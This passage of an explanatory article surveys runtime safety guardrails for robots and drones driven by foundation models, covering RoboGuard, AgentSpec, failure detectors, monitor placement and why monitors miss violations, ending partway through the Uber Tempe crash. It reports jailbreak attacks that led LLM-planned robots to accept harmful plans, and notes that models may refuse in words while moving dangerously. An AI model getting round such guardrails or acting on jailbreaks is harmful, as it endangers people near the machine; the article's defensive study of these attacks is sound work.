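The F-16's ground-collision system has to prevent one kind of accident, which engineers can describe with a terrain map and equations of motion. A robot driven by a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) takes open-ended instructions, so anybody who talks to it can give it a task its engineers never considered.

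Suppose someone tells a household robot to "give her something to cut the string with", and "her" is a four-year-old. The robot picks up a kitchen knife, carries it over slowly and places it gently in the child's hand. Its speed, position and contact force all stay within their limits, so a safety filter that checks only those would pass every command. The danger comes from the object and who receives it. The warehouse arm could create a similar danger by stacking leaking batteries next to a heater.

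A rule against such an action is a semantic constraint, meaning that software has to interpret objects, people and instructions to tell whether the robot is breaking it. Developers can't yet leave this to the model that drives the robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test called SafeAgentBench, with instructions such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. The most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. Even a refusal may not help, because a model can refuse in writing while producing a dangerous movement.

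### How does a two-speed guardrail work?

Interpreting a scene takes a large model, which is too slow to check every movement. Li and colleagues therefore describe a design with two loops. A slow loop runs about once a second and uses language and vision models to turn the rules and the current scene into formal constraints. A fast loop runs about 100 times a second and changes any movement that would break those constraints.

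In the knife example, the slow loop might identify the knife and the child, then require the robot's hand to stay at least a metre from the child while holding the knife. The fast loop only has to compare positions. If the hand moves at 1 metre per second, it travels a metre between runs of the slow loop but only a centimetre between runs of the fast one.

The child also moves, so if only the slow loop updates her position and she runs at 2 metres per second, she could be 2 metres from where the fast loop places her. Engineers would have to raise the minimum distance to 3 metres, plus the robot's own stopping distance, or add a simple tracker that updates her position more often.

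The fast loop can also limit harm from unexpected contact. Some controllers make an arm behave like a spring with a damper, so it gives way when it bumps into something.

Correcting a learned model carries a risk that doesn't arise with a conventional controller. If a filter repeatedly nudges the warehouse arm away from a shelf, the camera's view may no longer resemble anything in the model's training data, and the model may drop the box even though each nudge was safe. Li and colleagues warn that filters can lower a robot's success rate in this way, and also by blocking valid actions close to a limit.

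### How does RoboGuard turn a written rule into a constraint?

RoboGuard is an example of the slow loop. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built it for robots whose plans come from a large language model (LLM). They tested it on a small wheeled robot that can go to a place, look for new objects or inspect something. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes general rules, such as "do not harm others", and lists the commands the robot can carry out.
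2. As the robot moves, its mapping software builds a graph of places and objects. The graph might show that a person is next to region 7.
3. A second language model goes through the rules one at a time and writes constraints for the current map. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't argue with it directly.
4. Ordinary software converts the constraints into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time.
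5. If the plan ends in a safe state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the software discards it and returns the safety constraints in its place.

The constraints are in temporal logic. To keep the robot away from the person, the second model could write G(!goto(region_7)), where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not".

A rule against blocking an exit takes the form G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit))), where F means "eventually". Whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later go somewhere else. This rule resembles the liveness properties that a monitor can't enforce on a moving machine. RoboGuard can check it because it examines a finite plan before the robot sets off. A robot whose plan passes the check can still block the exit if its battery dies in the doorway.

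Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm accepts either the whole plan or none of it. If nine of ten steps are harmless, the robot doesn't automatically get a corrected plan with those nine.

RoboGuard also works at the level of whole actions. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that keeps a robot arm a minimum distance from a laptop, but enforcing such a rule during the movement requires a fast loop.

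### How well did RoboGuard work?

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching somebody. They phrased each in ten ways and tried each phrasing in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per method. Some methods were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| How the researchers requested harm | Harmful plans accepted without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
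|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak from a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak refined by an automated tool | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the harmless tasks in the main test. However, there were only ten, such as counting chairs or finding a lost computer, and few came close to breaking a rule. A request to fetch scissors for an adult would be a harder test of whether it refuses too much.

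On the real robot, jailbreaks succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. By the rule of three, zero successes in 35 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9% for RoboGuard. The true uncertainty is larger because the prompts were five versions each of seven behaviours, so the attempts were not independent.

In one of these trials, the robot received a prompt to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the robot's map at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let it explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. So the system can respond to changes during a task, but it can't protect somebody the robot hasn't detected.

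Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan-checking software always enforces the constraints it receives, whatever plan the first model proposes. The failures came from constraints that the second model wrote wrongly or left out. In some tests, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office building, 4.3% of jailbreaks succeeded when the second model reasoned step by step, and 12.8% when it wrote constraints without reasoning first. The figure rose to 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random.

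The second model was GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models would probably write better constraints, but they could also help attackers write better jailbreaks.

### Can people write the rules in advance?

RoboGuard generates its constraints while the robot is working, so nobody can inspect them first. AgentSpec, a small programming language for rules on AI agents, lets people write or approve each rule beforehand. A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, whenever a household robot is about to pour something, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. If the target is a laptop, the software stops the robot. Other rules can require a person's permission, substitute a different action, or send the action back to the language model for review.

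*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested runtime rules on a simulated household robot with ten categories of hazardous task. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the tasks in each of nine categories and none in the tenth. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

AgentSpec was also applied to Apollo, a software platform for self-driving cars, in eight scenarios where the car had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. One rule made the car keep a greater distance when another vehicle was within 10 metres. With the rules in place, the car passed every run.

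These perfect scores provide little evidence about how AgentSpec handles hazards that nobody anticipated, which are the main worry with open-ended instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote the household rules from descriptions of the risks they were going to test, and took both the driving rules and the driving scenarios from one earlier project. The tests do show that AgentSpec can express and enforce a suitable rule once somebody has thought of it.

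OpenAI's o1 model wrote ten household rules after being given 25 of 250 hazardous scenarios, and Wang and colleagues tested the rules on the rest. The rules had a precision of 95.6% but a recall of only 71%, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed almost three in ten hazards. For driving, o1 was given no example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight cases.

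### What did Qin's simulation measure?

Qin and colleagues' governance layer also monitors the robot during an action, and can pause it, stop it or return it to an earlier state. In 1,000 simulated trials of an arm on a mobile base, they compared the layer with simplified copies of RoboGuard and of Google's AutoRT, which filters tasks through a written "robot constitution".

| Measure | No enforcement | Filters that act only beforehand | Qin and colleagues' layer |
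|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Runtime violations detected | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation after conditions drifted | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recovery from failures | 33% | 32–38% | 91% |

About half of the trials included an attempt at an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other trials, the program simulated drift by introducing one of six problems, each equally often: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, an action that didn't achieve its expected result, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close.

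The monitor then detected each problem with a probability that the researchers had chosen in advance: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the type of workplace. These probabilities averaged 0.6, so the detection rate of 61.3% largely reflects the researchers' assumption. It isn't evidence that a real monitor would detect 61.3% of problems from its sensors.

Qin and colleagues discuss this objection. As they increased the probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. They argue that this reveals a trade-off, because a more sensitive monitor would also raise more false alarms. But they didn't measure false alarms during execution, so the experiment shows only the benefit of a more sensitive monitor.

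The test setup also guaranteed the rival filters' zeros, because the researchers' copies of those filters could not monitor a task once it was under way. The real RoboGuard rechecks plans whenever its map changes, as it did when the robot found a person, so it might have detected some of the same problems.

The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, its worst result and the one that matters most for the warehouse arm. By design, it ignored a person's proximity unless someone had classified the workplace as shared with people. That would be dangerous if a warehouse opened a new aisle beside the arm and didn't update the classification.

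This design choice may also make the main result look better than it is. If the monitor detected 61.3% of violations, it missed 38.7%, but the reported rate of unsafe continuation is only 22.2%. The other 16.5% of violations are counted as neither detected nor unsafe continuation. When the researchers varied the detection probability, this share was about 20% at settings of 0.6 and below, but only 4% at 0.8 and above. The monitor responds to people only at settings above 0.7, so most of the uncounted cases probably involved people it was set to ignore. Counting them as unsafe continuation would raise the rate to as much as 38.7%.

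The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that a robot needs a planned recovery as well as an alarm. It is still unknown whether a real monitor could recognise the six problems through noisy sensors, or whether a real arm could recover from them. Even in simulation, attempts to return the robot to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time.

### How can software detect that a learned policy is failing?

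RoboGuard, AgentSpec and Qin's layer all check named actions, such as "go to region 7" or "grasp the box". A vision-language-action model may produce small movements directly, with no named action to check. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their layer would have to limit speeds and positions for such a model, or work with a planner that breaks the task into named steps.

Another approach is to train a detector to recognise when the robot's behaviour is going wrong. Li and colleagues describe two with different sources of evidence:

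- SAFE examines the internal activity of the vision-language-action model. It learns which patterns tend to come before a failure, so that it can raise an alarm before the robot drops or hits something.
- RC-NF examines the movements of the robot and the relevant objects. It learns from successful demonstrations how they normally move during each task, and raises an alarm when the current movement looks very unlikely. It produces a signal in under 100 milliseconds, which can make the robot return to an earlier state or plan again.

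Researchers often score such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator also needs the detection rate, false alarm rate and warning time at the threshold the robot will use.

Suppose the warehouse arm performs 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 20 of them. A detector that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks would catch 16 failures a day and interrupt 49 tasks that were going well. Three-quarters of its alarms would be false, even though both rates sound good.

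An alarm must also leave time for the fallback action. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the detector takes 0.1 seconds to produce a signal, the first signs of trouble must appear at least 0.4 seconds before the harm. RC-NF's 100 milliseconds is computing time, so it doesn't show how long before a failure the alarm comes. A monitor that queries a large model once a second is probably too slow to prevent a collision, but it could detect that the arm has picked up the wrong box before a lorry drives away with it.

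### How can engineers set the alarm threshold?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold from past runs without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers want false alarms on no more than 5% of the arm's successful tasks. They record 99 successful runs that they didn't use to train the detector, note the highest alarm score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores.

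If the next successful run is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. Only five of those places are above the 95th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, for n recorded runs and a permitted false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". If k is larger than n, there aren't enough runs to set a threshold. A false alarm rate of one in 1,000, for example, requires at least 999 successful runs.

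The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded. For any particular set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%, and recording more runs narrows this range.

This version of the method also does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit but miss about 95% of failures. Engineers have to measure the detection rate separately, using runs in which the robot failed.

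The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run and the recorded runs are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Deployment can easily break this assumption. If the engineers recorded their runs in summer and low winter sun now shines into the camera, every score might rise and the arm might keep stopping. A new type of box, a worn gripper or a model update could have the same effect. A change could also lower the scores of failed runs, so the detector would miss more of them without a rise in false alarms to warn the operator.

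The enforcement layer itself can break the assumption. If engineers record their runs with the fast loop switched off, its corrections will later produce movements that the recorded runs didn't contain. They should set the threshold with the complete system running, and again after any important change. A reviewer can compare the share of successful tasks that triggered an alarm with the promised 5%.

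### Who checks the model that does the checking?

One objection is that these systems replace one unverified model with two. RoboGuard's proof covers the software that enforces the constraints, but not the language model that writes them, which can be wrong. The two models may also make the same mistakes. In RoboGuard's tests, both the planner and the model that wrote the constraints were versions of GPT-4o. If neither recognises that a bottle contains bleach, the second model won't catch the planner's mistake.

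An imperfect check can still prevent a lot of harm, even though a language model's judgement isn't a guarantee. RoboGuard cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 92.3% to 2.3%, partly because its second model had a different job and never received the attacker's instruction. AgentSpec also lets people review rules before using them, although a review can't reveal every hazard the rules have missed. The enforcement software then applies the same rule every time.

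Engineers can also limit the damage with a verified fast layer. Its basic limits on speed, force and position should stay in place whatever the slow loop does, and the slow loop should be able to tighten those limits but never loosen them. If the slow loop misclassifies a worker as a coat on a hook, the arm will still stop at the usual distance if the fast layer has its own scanner. The robot also needs a default response for when the slow loop crashes. Qin and colleagues chose to halt all actions, though they note that halting can itself be harmful when a task is urgent.

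How much a verified fast layer helps depends on the kind of harm. Most serious injuries from the warehouse arm would involve speed, force or distance, so it could prevent many of them even if the language model were useless. But the household robot can hand the child the knife without breaking any of the basic limits, so the child's safety depends on whether an unverified model recognises the knife and the child. Until there is better evidence from real homes, the family could require an adult's approval before the robot picks up anything sharp, but the robot would still have to recognise sharp objects, so keeping the knives in a locked drawer is more reliable.

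## What has to run on the machine itself?

The limits on a household robot's speed and force can run on a different computer from the model that recognises knives and children, even in a different building. A remote server has far more computing power than a robot or drone can carry, and the operator can update it without touching any of the machines. But a check that keeps a drone inside its boundary must finish while the drone can still brake in time, and the network may be slow or unavailable at that moment.

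Network delays can vary widely. In *Software Optimization and Orchestration for Heterogeneous and Distributed Architectures*, Lumpp (2024) timed messages between a mobile factory robot and an external server. They took about 3 milliseconds on a quiet network and 10 on a congested one, but the slowest took 115. The delivery drone would fly 1.7 metres in that time. Engineers could add that distance to its safety margin if no message ever took longer, but a drone behind a tall building might get no reply at all.

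Distance matters less than whether the delay has a reliable upper limit. *Safety-Critical Edge Robotics Architecture with Bounded End-to-End Latency* (2024) proposes running a robot's safety-critical software on a nearby server, connected by a local wireless network designed to provide such a limit. This could suit the warehouse arm, because its owner controls the building's network and the arm can usually stop safely if the server stops replying. It's much less suitable for a drone crossing a town on a public network.

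### Which jobs belong where?

A sensible design divides the work between a small safety processor, the main onboard computer and a remote service. The deadlines below are rough figures for the drone and the arm.

| Place | Suitable jobs | Deadline | Computing cost | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety processor | Checking distance, speed and boundaries; braking or hovering | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Small and fixed | Carries on as before |
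| Main onboard computer | Recognising people and objects, predicting paths, planning | Tens of milliseconds to about a second | Large and variable, shared with the AI that does the task | Carries on without new information from outside |
| Remote service | Approving flights, distributing rules and maps, searching logs | Seconds to days | Small on the machine, but uses the network | The machine relies on its last valid rules, or starts a fallback action |

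The safety processor has to sit between the main computer and the motors. If the main computer can also reach the motors by another route, such as a maintenance connection, the safety processor may detect a dangerous command but can't block it.

Engineers also have to choose what the machine does when it loses contact with the remote service. The arm could hold a permission that expires after a second, so it stops unless the server keeps renewing it. The same rule would be dangerous for the drone, which might have to land on a road whenever it lost its signal. It makes more sense to require a fresh approval before take-off and let the drone finish an approved route without a connection.

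### What does a safety processor need?

A safety processor needs a limit on how long each check can take. Measurements alone can't establish that limit, because the slowest case may not have happened yet, so engineers prefer programs simple enough to analyse in advance. If a program has no loops and uses a fixed amount of memory, they can work out the maximum number of instructions it could run in one check.

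Even a simple program can finish late if it shares a processor with other software. The arm on Lumpp's robot needed a message from its driver software every 8 milliseconds and stopped if one arrived more than 0.7 milliseconds late. Lumpp compared three ways of running the driver alongside the rest of the robot's software.

| Arrangement | Deadlines the driver missed | Longest delay past a deadline |
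|---|---|---|
| Standard scheduling software, which ignores deadlines | 24.5% | Not reported, but the arm stopped |
| Driver and mapping software both get priority on one onboard computer | 1.28% | 0.95 ms |
| Driver gets priority on board, mapping software moves to the server | 0.17% | 0.49 ms |

Only the third arrangement kept the arm working. The server made the robot more reliable by taking over less urgent work, which freed the onboard computer for the task that couldn't wait.

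The safety processor also needs its own memory, or hardware that stops other programs from writing to its part of shared memory. Otherwise, a fault in the route planner could overwrite the coordinates of the permitted area. The safety processor should have a separate power supply too, because a surge in the AI processor's power demand could lower the voltage of a shared supply and restart both processors mid-flight.

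If the monitor itself stops, a watchdog can take over. This timer starts a fallback action unless the monitor keeps resetting it. Suppose the drone's monitor resets the timer every 50 milliseconds and the watchdog acts after 150 milliseconds without a reset. The drone could fly 2.25 metres without protection before the watchdog responds, so engineers have to add that distance to the margin. The monitor should reset the timer only after completing a check on fresh data, because a program stuck on an old position might otherwise keep resetting it.

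A watchdog can usually cut power to the arm's motors and let the brakes hold the arm in place. Cutting power to the drone's motors would make it fall, so its watchdog has to switch to a second controller that can make the drone hover or land. In either case, the watchdog can detect that the monitor has stopped but can't detect incorrect output from a monitor that is still running.

### How can an operator update rules and maps safely?

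Anyone who can replace the drone's map can disable its boundary without touching the enforcement software. A common protection is for the operator to sign each new map digitally with a secret key, and for the drone to accept the map only if the matching public key confirms the signature. The drone should also reject maps with version numbers lower than its current one, because an attacker could otherwise send it an old map with a genuine signature.

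Simple, inexpensive microcontrollers can support secure updates. *CASU* (2022) describes a system for them that needs about 3% more logic circuits and 0.3% more registers (small stores for data) than an earlier security design.

A signature proves who approved a map, but the map may still contain mistakes. The machine can catch some of these itself, for example by refusing to take off if its current position lies outside the new permitted area. It should install map updates only while standing still, and each update should be installed completely or not at all.

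Engineers can put a new rule in the monitor's code or in data that the code reads. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes monitors for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. Engineers had to regenerate and reinstall these monitors before each flight. The paper suggests standard monitors with adjustable values as a partial solution. Engineers could then verify the code once and change only a height limit or a set of coordinates, but a new kind of rule would still need new code.

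### How do engineers generate a monitor?

Engineers can write a monitor by hand or use one of several tools that generate it from a short description of the rule. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Copilot, which NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers.

Copilot treats each sensor as a stream of values. In the paper's example, a thermostat averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. Copilot converts this description into a C program, which most small processors can run. The program stores five readings and overwrites the oldest when a new one arrives, so its memory use never grows. It also contains no loops or recursion (procedures that call themselves), which makes its running time easier to limit.

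When a condition is met, the program calls a response function. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains that engineers have to write that function themselves. Copilot therefore enforces a rule only if that function can brake the machine or block a command.

The generator can also make mistakes. Scott and colleagues built a second tool that tries to prove that the C program behaves exactly like the original description. It found several bugs in Copilot. One was in a function that returns the sign of a number, which returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A drone monitor that used this function on the drone's speed could have treated a hovering drone as moving forwards. The proof covers only the translation, so a monitor would still pass if the original description had the wrong height limit.

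The monitor R2U2 checks rules written in temporal logic and runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) reports that one version used an FPGA already on board an unmanned aircraft. The monitor read sensor values from the aircraft's internal data connection but couldn't write to it, which kept it from disrupting the flight. Another component would have had to act on its warnings. Engineers have installed both R2U2 and Copilot on aircraft, according to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

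A third tool, RTLola, also works with streams and can turn a description into an FPGA circuit. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used it to develop monitors for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned helicopters. According to *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020), RTLola monitors can run on small FPGA boards that use less than 2 watts, because each circuit contains only the operations its rules need. For comparison, the delivery drone in the earlier battery example uses 500 watts to fly.

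### What can move to the cloud?

Monitors that run as ordinary software on the main computer can have much higher overhead. *Edge-Cloud Orchestration of Assertion-Based Monitors for Robotic Applications* (Bombieri, Germiniani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform that moves monitors between a robot and remote computers as the workload changes. Co-author Lumpp's thesis gives detailed measurements of such a platform.

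Every computer in the system has a copy of every monitor, but only one copy of each is active. To move a monitor, the platform sends the monitor's current state and unprocessed sensor events to the destination, then activates the copy there. The events are small because the platform reduces each one to a true or false value, such as whether the speed is above zero. Both computers briefly collect events during the move so that none are lost.

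Lumpp tried this with 201 monitors on a mobile robot with an arm, which worked on a production line. The robot's software had to update the motor speeds at least every 125 milliseconds. Without monitors, each update took 115 milliseconds. With all 201 monitors on the computer that handled navigation, each update took 140 milliseconds, and the robot moved in the wrong direction. One monitor correctly reported that the robot hadn't reached its destination in time, a failure the monitors themselves had caused. After the platform moved 150 of them to a server, the update time fell to 125 milliseconds, which was just fast enough for the robot to work normally, with no time to spare.

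The robot's average use of computing power and network capacity during its mission changed as follows.

| Resource | Without monitors | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation computer's processor | 38.6% | 45.5% |
| Second onboard computer's processor | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| External server's processor | 31.0% | 51.0% |
| Wi-Fi traffic | 0.31 MiB/s | 0.39 MiB/s |
| Wired traffic | 1.31 MiB/s | 1.41 MiB/s |

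Each computer also needed about 40 megabytes of extra memory. This overhead is modest on average for 201 rules, but it had short peaks. When many monitors moved to one computer at once, its processor use sometimes exceeded the limit that Lumpp had set, and the platform had to move some of the monitors again.

If every computer is overloaded, the platform discards old events. In a separate test, the monitors needed 18% of a server's processor when only 8% was free, and discarding events cut their use to 7.5%. Discarding events can cause the monitors to miss violations, so Lumpp advises against it for safety-critical rules.

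The platform also chooses the arrangement with the shortest expected delays, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum delay. Bombieri and colleagues leave that guarantee to future work. Until it exists, an operator could let the platform move a monitor that checks whether deliveries arrive on time, but should keep the collision-prevention monitor on the robot.

### Can sensors in the building protect workers?

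In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a commercial platform that separates safety functions from AI in a similar way. Its onboard computer has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections for sensors and motors. The main processor can also run two isolated systems, one for AI and one for safety functions. The robot maker Agility is using the platform in a system that detects people near its humanoid robot, Digit.

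Halos can also use cameras fixed to the building. Such a camera could cover the new aisle behind the warehouse arm, which the arm's own scanner can't see. FORT Robotics (2026), which is building a product on this part of Halos, says it can prevent accidents and reduce unnecessary slowdowns.

A camera used to reduce slowdowns has to meet stricter requirements than one used only to prevent accidents. If the camera can only make the arm slow down or stop, a failed connection leaves the arm no more dangerous than it was without the camera. But if the arm runs faster whenever the camera reports an empty aisle, a missed worker or an outdated message could cause an injury. Engineers would then have to verify the camera, its software and the network as strictly as the arm's own scanner. They would also have to account for the camera's delay when calculating the stopping distance, and make the arm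 return to its slower speed when messages stop arriving.

The evidence for the platform's safety comes mostly from companies that sell it or build on it. NVIDIA says two German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed that its safety work complies with the relevant standards. It also describes the safety island as capable of meeting SIL 3, the second strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508. That means a manufacturer could use the island in a system that meets SIL 3, but would still have to show that the finished robot does. NVIDIA provides its guide to using the platform in safety systems only under a non-disclosure agreement.

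FORT Robotics adds that the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory is competent to inspect, but this laboratory belongs to NVIDIA, whose platform it promotes. FORT's announcement includes no figures for how often the cameras miss a worker or how much time the system saves. A warehouse owner would need an independent test of the complete installation, including its blind spots and how it responds to a lost connection.

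### What changes when there is a fleet?

An operator with hundreds of drones can't update them all at once, because some will be in the air and others will be switched off or out of range. Waymo's first school bus fix took 12 days to reach its whole fleet, and during that time two vehicles on the same street could have treated the same bus differently.

If a city closes an area at noon, a drone that took off at 11:50 may still have the old map. The operator could give every map an expiry time and refuse take-off to any drone whose map would expire during the flight. That works for planned closures, but an emergency closure has to reach drones already in the air, and some may not receive it. Each entry in the intervention log should include the version of the rules the drone was using. Otherwise, a reviewer might blame the software for flying through an area that the drone's map showed as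 open.

Some constraints apply only between machines. To check that it is at least 20 metres from every other drone, a drone has to detect the others or receive their positions. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, warns that interference can make the links between drones unreliable. Delays also make position reports out of date, so the drones have to keep a larger gap.

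The number of pairs that could collide also grows quickly, from 45 in a fleet of 10 drones to 124,750 in a fleet of 500. A central service can avoid checking most of these pairs by reserving a separate corridor for each drone, with a gap of at least 20 metres between corridors. Each drone then has to stay inside its own corridor, which it can enforce without a connection. But fewer drones can use the same airspace, because each reserves space that it occupies only briefly.

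Machines from different manufacturers may also have to work together without being tested together. *Live in ConSerts* (2021) describes monitors that use safety models prepared in advance to assess such situations during operation. For example, the warehouse arm might load a visiting mobile robot at full speed only while that robot confirms that its sensors for detecting people are working.

A fallback action that suits one machine can also go badly wrong when a whole fleet uses it. TII reports that a technical fault disrupted a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. As many as 440 tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water, but nobody was hurt. TII argues that backup control systems with machine learning could have reduced the risk, but it offers no test of that claim. A simpler precaution would be to store a map of suitable landing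 places on every drone and assign each drone its own place before take-off, so that hundreds don't head for the same spot when the connection fails.

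## Why would a monitor miss a violation?

A monitor can miss a violation even if it has its own processor, power supply and up-to-date map. Someone must write the rule correctly, sensors must measure the right quantities, software must interpret the readings, and the check must finish in time. A mistake at any of these stages is enough to miss a violation, and different mistakes leave different traces in the records.

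### Where does the information go wrong?

The monitor may be checking the wrong rule. Suppose a permit requires the delivery drone to stay within 120 metres of the ground, but an engineer writes the limit as height above the take-off point. If the drone takes off from a hill and crosses a valley 50 metres lower, it can fly 170 metres above the ground without triggering an alarm. Its log will show no violation, so the evidence has to come from outside, as much of it did in the Waymo school bus case.

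A monitor can miss violations of a correct rule if the machine doesn't measure what the rule refers to. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The software's operating conditions included clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor that checked those conditions received only the aircraft's position and angles. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the test images, those inputs stayed the same, so the monitor couldn't detect the change. The sign of such a gap is that the monitor reports normal conditions while the software it protects makes more mistakes.

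Software may also misread correct sensor data. In a simulation described in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), an aircraft steered by a camera-based neural network ran off the runway because a runway marking misled the network. When the researchers covered the marking, the aircraft completed its route. The log of such a failure can look consistent because each steering command suits the position the network estimated. Finding the error requires comparing that estimate with another source, such as satellite navigation. Deliberate interference with a sensor can have the same effect.

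The monitor's model of the machine can also go out of date. The delivery drone in the earlier calculation needs 27 metres to stop because it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a heavier parcel reduces that to 4, it needs almost 33 metres. An enforcement layer that acts 30 metres from the boundary will then let the drone cross it, even if the position estimate is exact. Worn brakes on the warehouse arm or ice on the drone's propellers would cause the same problem. The machine takes longer to stop than the model predicts, so a reviewer may spot the trend in the intervention log before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a model that allows for a range of behaviour, but that range has to include the real load.

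A violation can also fall between two checks. The simulated aircraft in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) taxied at 5 metres per second and used one camera image a second, so it travelled 5 metres between images. A monitor that checked a drone's position once a second could miss the drone crossing a 10-metre-wide forbidden strip at 15 metres per second. Every logged position would be legal, but a line between two consecutive positions would cross the strip.

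Engineers sometimes delay an alarm on purpose, because reacting to every brief deviation would cause too many false alarms. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a NASA monitor for an unmanned aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway using a neural network and a camera on its wing. One rule is broken only if the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. But at 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees off course would drift more than 4 metres in that time. When a check is too late, the log shows that the violation began before the alarm.

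Finally, the machine may leave its operating conditions. NASA's network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. In a flight simulator, it performed well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. Nothing had broken, but the failures clustered at a particular time of day, which was a clue that the conditions had changed. On other machines, failures might cluster in one place or one kind of weather.

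### What happened in Tempe?

Several of these causes combined in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

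| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
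| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator turns the steering wheel |

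The car first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, far more distance than it needed to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was crossing the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict her movement, it assumed she would travel along her lane.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her speed only if it had continuously identified her as a pedestrian.

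Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster increase in braking than a set limit. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It gave the operator no alert when that second began. It then braked up to its limits if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

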